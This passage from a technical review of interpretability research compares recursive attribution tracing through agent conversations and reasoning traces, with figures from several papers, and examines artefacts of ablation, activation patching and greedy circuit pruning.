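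With average attention, recursion raised source recall from 11–38% in one pass to 82–94% across four open models and both collections. Edge F1 rose by 23 to 44 points with either average attention or AT2, which learns a weight for each attention head. The next table separates the effect of recursion from that of the fixed tool links. It also includes AttnTrace, which scores text by attention over many random samples of the context. The table's figures are percentages averaged over the four models.

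| Measure | Scorer | Collection | One pass | With tool links | With recursion too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall | Attention | ConFETTI | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Source recall | Attention | TauBench | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Source recall | AttnTrace | ConFETTI | 46.8 | 60.7 | 86.6 |
| Source recall | AttnTrace | TauBench | 28.1 | 32.1 | 64.8 |
| Edge F1 | Attention | ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
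| Edge F1 | Attention | TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |
| Edge F1 | AttnTrace | ConFETTI | 24.5 | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| Edge F1 | AttnTrace | TauBench | 11.8 | 14.6 | 20.8 |

With average attention, the tool links alone provide more than half of the gain in Edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. They add almost nothing to source recall on TauBench, so Tang and colleagues conclude that recursion is responsible for the gain in recall. That is probably right, but the comparison does not include recursion without the links. A trace that reaches a tool result could not continue without a link, so part of the gain may come from combining recursion with the links.

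Source recall also favours methods that return more turns. A single pass returns at most three, while the recursive graphs on TauBench averaged about 18 in conversations that averaged 27, although the 85% rule may remove some of these before scoring. The F1 score for finding the right turns is a fairer measure because it also penalises wrong turns, and recursion raised it from 24.4 to 67.8 for Llama-3.1-8B on TauBench.

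ContextCite estimates how much the target's probability falls when parts of the context are hidden, without reading attention. In one pass on ConFETTI it found only 38% to 41% of the sources, and recursion raised this to between 83% and 85%, so the single-pass failure is not specific to attention weights. Another scorer compares the meaning of sentences using a small text-matching model. Recursion raised its source recall from 58.5% to 80.7% on ConFETTI and nearly doubled it to 76.5% on TauBench. A method can thus find most of the original sources without any information about the model that wrote the conversation, so high source recall is weak evidence of what happened inside that model. Text matching was much worse at finding the links, with an Edge F1 of 37.4 on ConFETTI and 14.7 on TauBench even with recursion.

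Sources further back in a chain also tend to be further back in the text, and language models often use distant text poorly. Tang and colleagues therefore separated the number of links from the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of sources that average attention recovered.

| Links to the source | Turns to the source | ConFETTI, one pass | ConFETTI, recursive | TauBench, one pass | TauBench, recursive |
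|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 65.0 | 90.4 | 59.1 | 76.0 |
| 1 | 10 or more | 31.8 | 95.5 | 18.6 | 92.8 |
| 2–3 | 1–4 | 29.9 | 91.4 | 21.0 | 66.7 |
| 2–3 | 10 or more | 16.4 | 91.4 | 3.7 | 91.2 |

The paper emphasises the number of links, but in these rows distance matters about as much. A source one link away but ten or more turns back is about as hard to find in one pass as a nearby source two or three links away. Recursion helps with both problems because it replaces one long search with several short ones.

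One pass missed a smaller share of the sources when the model that read a transcript had also written it. After Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B regenerated the assistant's turns, one pass with average attention found 70% and 64% of the sources on ConFETTI, while recursion found 98% and 94%. On TauBench, one pass still found only 31% and 27%. These figures cover only the targets whose whole chain survived the rewriting, which may be the easier ones.

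### What the reference graphs record

Four OpenAI models proposed the reference graphs, and the researchers chose among the proposals mainly by majority vote. Three of the researchers checked 100 graphs from the earliest model and found 95 correct or nearly so. The three later models agreed closely with one another, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the turns they included.

Their instructions were to identify which earlier turns supplied content that the target needed. The reference graphs therefore describe dependencies in the text, and the paper states that they don't record the model's internal causes. A model may guess an answer that an earlier turn also contains, and the reference graph would still mark that turn as the source. The instructions also required every tool result to depend only on the call that produced it. Tokengeist uses the same rule for its fixed links, so those links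 match the reference by design whenever the trace reaches the right tool result.

Long chains in these conversations almost always pass through tools, so the benchmark cannot show how well recursion would trace a long conversation without tools. Tang and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. All four tracing models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters each.

Even so, a text-level trace can help find errors. In one conversation, a user asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway. The correct trace for its report leads to the first request, which the agent had followed, not to the correction it ignored. On passages with errors of this kind, recursion improved the F1 score for finding the source of the error by 40 to 50 points over a single pass with average attention or AT2. Recursion is moderately slower,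 taking about three to four times as long as a single pass in the main comparisons.

### Adding up every path through a reasoning trace

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, which raises the same problem within a single response. Tracing each token in turn would take many rounds of scoring. VTRACE, the method from *Tracing the Evidence*, makes one table of direct scores between tokens and does the rest with algebra. Let W be that table, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, with Wᵢⱼ the direct influence of token i on a later token j. The combined influence is

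R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix and γ sets the weight of each additional link. An entry of W² adds up all the two-link paths between a pair of tokens, W³ does the same for three links, and so on. The series ends because every link runs forward in the text.

For example, let token 1 be part of the input, token 2 a reasoning step and token 3 the answer. If W₁₂ = 0.8, W₂₃ = 1, W₁₃ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, then

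R₁₃ = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25.

Most of the input's influence on the answer passes through the reasoning step. As in the linear graphs above, a single calculation replaces step-by-step tracing. It has an advantage over ordinary attribution because the table includes the input's influence on the written reasoning as well as on the answer.

The paper illustrates the gain with a photograph in which a police officer's cap is the important evidence. Direct scores rank the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding all the paths raises it to second, because its influence is spread over words such as "wearing" and "badge". This is a single chosen example, but the paper also tests VTRACE on the benchmark MMStar by removing image patches in order of importance and measuring how likely the original response remains. The average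 likelihood was 0.352 for VTRACE and 0.384 for the best of seven other methods, where lower is better. VTRACE also computes its direct scores in a new way, so the path sum may not account for all of this gain.

One of the seven, FlashTrace, scored 0.394. This 2026 method traces influence back through generated tokens for a limited number of rounds. *DeltaTrace* (2026) also compares its method with FlashTrace, but treats the reasoning and the answer as one target and gives each source token a single signed score for its effect on the whole response. On Qwen3.5-9B, it did better than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. A well-chosen target can therefore compete with tracing in several rounds, although the two methods also differ in how they calculate each score.

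### Removing reasoning steps one at a time

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a similar table by intervention. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the response into units such as sentences. It deletes one unit at a time and measures how much the log-probability of every later unit changes, while keeping the wording of those units fixed. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier unit, when present, adds a fixed amount to a later unit's log-probability. Because each deletion affects all the later units, one run per unit is enough to fill the table.

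The researchers tested the rankings by deleting up to a fifth of the earlier units, most important first, and scoring the resulting damage. On school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, AttriCoT scored 231. Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time, scored 196, and rankings from a prompted language model scored at most 136. AttriCoT led on nearly all combinations of model and dataset. However, the test favours AttriCoT because it uses the same deletions and log-probabilities as the method itself.

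Doubling the number of runs, with the extra runs deleting two units at once, raised the score only from 231 to 232. This small increase is weak evidence about interactions between reasoning steps, because the linear model has no term for them.

AttriCoT measures direct effects. If a summary repeats the user's order number, deleting the user's message leaves the summary unchanged, so the message may get little credit for the final answer. Measuring the total effect would mean deleting the message and having the model rewrite everything after it. Some researchers resample reasoning this way, but it takes much more computation. Chaining the direct scores is a substitute that takes less computation, but it assumes that influence passes along the chain in proportion to those scores.

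The same table also suggests that reasoning models don't rely only on their latest reasoning steps. The importance of the prompt relative to earlier reasoning fell after the first steps, then rose again between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through the response. Wei and colleagues interpret this as the model going back to the question to check its answer. Where that happens, there is a direct link to the prompt that one round of attribution could find.

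### A case where one pass did better

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) reports an experiment in which examining the whole record of an AI agent's work at once was better for finding the source of an error than examining it step by step. In one example, a company had lowered the limit above which its purchasing office must review invoices from $50,000 to $25,000, but the agent's written instructions still gave the old figure. For an invoice of $45,000, the agent read the instructions, ignored two warnings in database records, searched for the wrong document and told the user that no review was needed. The outdated instructions caused all of these mistakes, although every later step looks faulty.

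The researchers compared two ways of using a language model as the judge. One gave it the whole record in a single call. The other asked about each step separately, and the judge had to say whether that step had introduced the error, passed it on or made it worse. On ten hard cases with 14 or 15 steps, the single call found the faulty step in 40% and the separate calls in 20%. Zhao and colleagues explain that once an error has spread, every later step contains it, so a judge that sees one step at a time cannot tell which step had it first.

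The difference is four cases against two, which could easily be chance, and elsewhere the paper describes the two approaches as equivalent in accuracy. The task also differs from attribution, because the judge reads a record and gives an opinion without measuring anything in the network that produced it. The step-by-step judge considered each step in isolation, whereas Tokengeist's recursive tracing compares all the earlier turns at every round. The successful single call also included an instruction to work backward from the final response to the earliest step that conflicted with the user's correction. The result therefore supports comparing candidates side by side, which a recursive method can also do.

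### Errors over many hops

A recursive trace is correct only if every link in it is correct. If each round finds the right source 90% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of seven links is correct 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time. At 95% per round, the figure is 70%. Following three candidates at each step gives the right source more chances to appear, but it also brings in wrong ones. When Tang and colleagues kept the top three turns at every step without the 85% rule, Edge F1 on a set of held-out ConFETTI targets was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for a single candidate.

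The scoring method that works best in a single pass may also work poorly when applied recursively. With the small model Phi-4-mini on TauBench, a single pass of AttnTrace found 27.7% of the sources and average attention found 15.6%. With recursion, AttnTrace reached only 38.3%, while average attention reached 87.4%. AttnTrace was better at finding an original source directly but worse at finding the intermediate turns that a trace has to pass through.

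Errors in the size of a score multiply as well. If every link is 10% too strong, a path of eight links comes out more than twice as strong as it should, so long paths are overstated relative to short ones. Dividing credit among parts that nearly cancel distorts scores more. If two parts contribute +10 and −9, their sum is 1 and their shares are 10 and −9 times the credit available. Three such steps can multiply the credit by 1,000. Chen, Plaat and van Stein prevent this by never dividing by less than 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. In the example, the divisor becomes 15.2 instead of 1, and the shares become 0.66 and −0.59 times the credit available. With this change, the credit no longer adds up exactly to the output.

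Summing over all paths avoids picking a wrong branch, but it can amplify noise. Suppose every token has a meaningless direct score of 0.01 with every later token, after multiplying by γ. For two tokens with 500 others between them, the sum over all paths is 0.01 × 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.45, 145 times the direct score. VTRACE keeps only positive direct scores, so these errors cannot cancel, and only a small γ limits their growth.

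Attribution graphs have a related problem, because their features only approximate the parts of the network they represent. Kamath and colleagues considered two designs in which these approximation errors build up from layer to layer, and found that unexplained error dominated the attributions. They instead described the residual stream separately at every layer. This keeps the errors from building up but makes the steps through the MLPs nonlinear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

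## Artefacts produced by repeated ablation and pruning

Repeated ablation and pruning measure a network that earlier rounds have altered, so they can pick up effects that never occur in ordinary use. Recursive tracing can compound its own errors, but it measures the network in its normal state. Some artefacts of ablation and pruning come from the alterations, and others come from the search that chooses what to alter. Several also affect single-pass methods.

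### Combinations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping one ordinary value for another can take a network outside its normal range. Suppose that two activations, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. One input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first coordinate from the first input into the run on the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes of the patched activations.

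A single patch can create a combination of activations that no input would produce, so single-pass scores can also be affected. But repeated ablation fixes more components at once, and each one adds another chance of such a combination.

Many such combinations are harmless because the difference has no effect in later layers. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their toy circuit, three units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input of either class activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B input raises its score from 0 to 0.5, which changes the decision to A. The whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, so the changed decision does not show how the network distinguishes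 natural inputs of the two classes.

An intervention can also have an effect that appears only later. In an extended version of the circuit, the answer changes from A to a third class when another activation exceeds 1. The same patch lowers that threshold to 0.75. If a second round of ablation then raised the activation from 0.7 to 0.8, the answer would change, and the scores for that round would include an effect partly caused by the first intervention.

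Rushing and Nanda found that setting an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even when the head had been pushing it up. This was not caused by another component taking over, because only the final normalisation comes after these heads. They think many other cases of self-repair could be side effects of unfamiliar activations, although normalisation explains only part of what they measured.

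In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to find out how often such pathways mislead researchers. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the models' answers, but an intervention can activate them. Switching them off shows which successful interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", those interventions tended to leave activations closer to natural ones than interventions that worked through the model's own computation, so distance from natural activations was a poor sign that an intervention relied on a hidden pathway.

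An alternative test reruns the model while keeping each later neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the decision weakens sharply, it depended on abnormal activity. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, such as ordinary patching, depended on such activity. This result is the best available reply to the concern about unfamiliar activations.

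The reply is weaker for repeated ablation, which Liu and Chen did not test. Their method caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. The second kind of fault is what one would expect from removing many components together.

### The patching illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how a patch can appear to locate information in a place the network does not use. Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

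| Hidden unit | Normal value | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

Only h₃ carries the signal. Suppose the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally is patched from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. The two units share the difference of 4 in h₁, so each rises by 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had stored its input along that direction. But h₁ never affects the output, and h₂ is always 0 in normal use.

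Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. In the MLP of layer 8, they found a direction that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Patching along it lowered the margin on IOI by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the drop was 13.5%. Patching the whole layer raised the margin by 8%, so the layer did not seem to carry this information.

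Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects correct explanations. In the toy network, h₃ is plainly the right unit, but part of its direction cancels out when combined with h₂. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift was still large for one component, since three like it would be enough to change the answer.

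Given the first objection, removing the ignored part of a direction is not a reliable test of whether the model uses the rest. The result for the whole layer is better evidence of an illusion, although two parts of the layer that normally cancel each other out would also produce that result. Ablating whole heads does not involve choosing a direction, so the illusion is mainly a problem for methods that optimise a direction over many steps.

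### Optimal ablation

A poorly chosen replacement value can do more than delete information. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the additional effect spoofing. The replacement may make the rest of the network treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with what other components have computed. Their remedy is to replace the component with the constant that does least damage:

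a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x)),

where M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M_a(x) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over constants. Any damage above that minimum must therefore come from spoofing. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the minimum for the median component was 11.1% of the damage from setting it to zero and 33.0% of the damage from replacing it with its average. Most of the damage that ordinary ablation measured in these components therefore came from spoofing rather than from the loss of their information.

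Optimal ablation is hard to combine with step-by-step removal because the best replacement constant for one component depends on which others are missing. A greedy search would have to recalculate the constants for every candidate. Li and Janson found this impractical for ACDC and instead optimised a mask and the constants together. Optimal ablation also gives a score of zero to a component that outputs the same useful value on every prompt, because the best constant is that value.

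### Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

Researchers can disagree about whether a backup's response to damage, even if real, belongs in an explanation of normal behaviour. Edin and colleagues would leave it out because it contributed nothing to the actual answer. Wu and colleagues are more inclusive of dormant pathways and would consider a confirmed example interesting evidence about the network's latent causal structure.

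Backups also matter for switching a behaviour off, because removing only the active components will fail if others take over. They matter too for predicting how a network will behave on an unusual prompt that leaves the primary component inactive.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim it is meant to support. An effect's reliance on an unusual pathway may not matter if the claim is that a set of activations can control the output, but it does matter if the claim is that the model normally works this way. An explanation can therefore include a backup if it states under what condition the backup acts. One way to show that a backup is part of normal operation is to find unaltered prompts on which it makes a difference.

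### Order and threshold

Greedy pruning makes early choices that it never revisits. Suppose a network has two routes to the same output. Component a₁ feeds a₂, which adds 1 to the output, and b₁ feeds b₂, which adds 0.9. The total cannot rise above 1:

y = min(1, a₂ + b₂).

The search works backwards from the output and removes a component if doing so lowers y by less than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the search tests a₂ first. Removing a₂ lowers y from 1 to 0.9, so the search removes it. Removing b₂ as well would lower y to 0, so the search keeps b₂. It then removes a₁, which no longer feeds into anything, and keeps b₁, because b₂ depends on it. If the search tests b₂ first, it removes the b route instead.

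| Threshold | First test | Surviving route | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | a₂ | b₁ and b₂ | 0.9 |
| 0.15 | b₂ | a₁ and a₂ | 1 |
| 0.05 | a₂ | a₁ and a₂ | 1 |
| 0.05 | b₂ | a₁ and a₂ | 1 |

At the higher threshold, the two orders give circuits that share no components, and both come close to the full output. Either circuit is sufficient, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the surviving route is the only one in the network. The lower threshold gives a consistent result but hides the second route every time.

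A threshold also limits the loss at each step but not the total loss. If ten components each add 0.1 to an output of 1, a search with a threshold of 0.15 will remove all ten.

Scoring everything once makes the scores independent of order, but the researcher must still choose a cut-off. In this example, single ablation understates both routes, giving a₂ a score of 0.1 and b₂ a score of 0.

Li and Janson provide some evidence that greedy search also finds larger circuits than necessary. Their mask-learning method found an IOI circuit with 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit that matched the full model about as well. The two methods differ in other ways, so early choices may not explain the whole difference in size.

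### Variation between samples and measures

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate, which depends on the sampled prompts and perturbations and on the rule used to make a selection from the scores. Researchers seldom report how uncertain that estimate is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that small, reasonable changes to the ablation procedure often produce significantly different faithfulness scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite both papers as evidence of high variability across ablation methods, prompt distributions and data subsamples.

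*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for circuits from several methods. In the next table, a score of 1 means that the circuit's average margin for the right answer equals the full model's. The columns show what replaced everything outside the circuit.

| Task and circuit | Average values | Another prompt's values | Optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
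| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, edge pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| IOI, integrated gradients | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, integrated gradients | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The choice of replacement values for ablated activations can reverse a comparison between circuits. On the Docstring task, the hand-found circuit comes closer to the full model than ACDC's circuit when both are tested with average values, but ACDC's circuit comes closer when the values are taken from another prompt.

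Integrated gradients, the single-pass method, varies least on IOI but more than ACDC on Docstring, so the figures do not show that repetition makes circuits less stable. The integrated gradients circuit for IOI also has 6,498 edges, compared with 402 for ACDC, and its size alone may make it less sensitive to what replaces the edges outside it.

Sampling error can still have larger consequences in a step-by-step search. Suppose the threshold in the two-route example is 0.1. A slight error in measuring the effect of removing a₂ then determines whether the search removes the whole a route, and therefore which network it uses for every later test. In a single-pass ranking, the same error changes only one score.

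### Searching against one measure

A search that tries many alterations and keeps those that improve a measure may exploit the measure. Liu and Chen observed this when they trained DAS on models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways produced abnormal activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. When they barred DAS from the main directions the model normally uses, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

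The results depended on the task and model. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, at most about 7% of DAS's successes relied mainly on planted pathways. A similarly restricted search found possible real examples of the fault in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, where up to about 30% of its successes on the agreement task relied on abnormal activity, depending on the restriction. No such cases appeared in the other three models.

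Zhang and colleagues looked for a related fault in circuits. If a circuit explains how a model works, it should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong, and replaced everything outside each circuit with average values. The table shows the percentage of IOI prompts on which each circuit gave the same answer as the model.

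| Circuit | Size | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3 | 11.8 |
| Edge pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3 | 11.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 6,498 edges | 99.1 | 41.7 |

Each of these circuits fails to reproduce most of the model's errors and, because there are only two possible answers, gives the right name on those prompts instead. This happened even though all three automated methods aimed to match the model's full output probabilities, not just its right answers. The hand-found circuit has the same weakness, so repeated automated search cannot be the only cause.

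This may be partly because GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on this task, failing on less than 1% of the test prompts. But the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain it. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-2B answered 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Wrong answers also tend to have small margins, so any approximation can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, the difference shrank or disappeared in several settings, though it remained in all the IOI circuits in the table.

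Repeated search can also repair an explanation. A further experiment started from the hand-found IOI circuit and added heads at particular token positions one at a time, choosing those that reproduced more of the model's errors with little loss of agreement on right answers. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the circuit with 63 additions reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors.

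Some of the newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit again gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors. The added heads therefore help explain mistakes that the intact model makes on ordinary prompts, and are not merely a response to damage.

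### Controls

No single control rules out every artefact:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing random parts that do similar damage | A general response to damage | Whether the effect occurs in normal use |
| Holding normalisation at its intact values | Rescaling of the remaining signal | Changes in later heads and neurons |
| Using several replacement values | An effect of one particular value | Faults common to all the values |
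| Shuffling the search order | An arbitrary choice between routes | Routes that no order selects |
| Testing on held-out prompts | A fit to the prompts used in the search | A fit to the measure |
| Using a network with known structure | Mistakes that only a known answer exposes | Whether trained networks are similar |

Random removals are informative only if they do about as much damage as the removals under study. When Gong and colleagues matched the damage, the recovery of the backup heads disappeared. The equivalent for a search that adds components is a random addition of the same size and kind, as in the experiment on model errors.

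Freezing normalisation also puts the model in an unnatural state, because the scale no longer fits the altered residual stream. An effect that appears both with and without freezing is therefore more convincing than one that appears only with freezing. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero as a replacement value, since it changes the size of the stream most.

Shuffling the pruning order would reveal both routes in the earlier example at a threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.05, so researchers need to vary the threshold as well. Components that survive pruning in every order are hard to replace, while those that survive in only some orders may belong to alternative routes.

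A dormant pathway can work as well on new prompts as on old ones, so success on held-out prompts does not guarantee that a mechanism is part of the model's normal operation. When Makelov and colleagues tested their direction in GPT-2 small on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, the apparent illusion persisted. Testing a different property, such as whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, guards against fitting the circuit to the original measure.

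Networks compiled from written programs have a known structure, but most of the ones Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined had almost no interactions, so a method could pass tests on them without being able to handle redundancy. Planting a pathway in a trained model avoids this problem because the rest of the model remains realistic. Researchers could test repeated ablation by planting a backup and checking whether the method finds it, then running the method on the unmodified model to see whether it reports the same components there.
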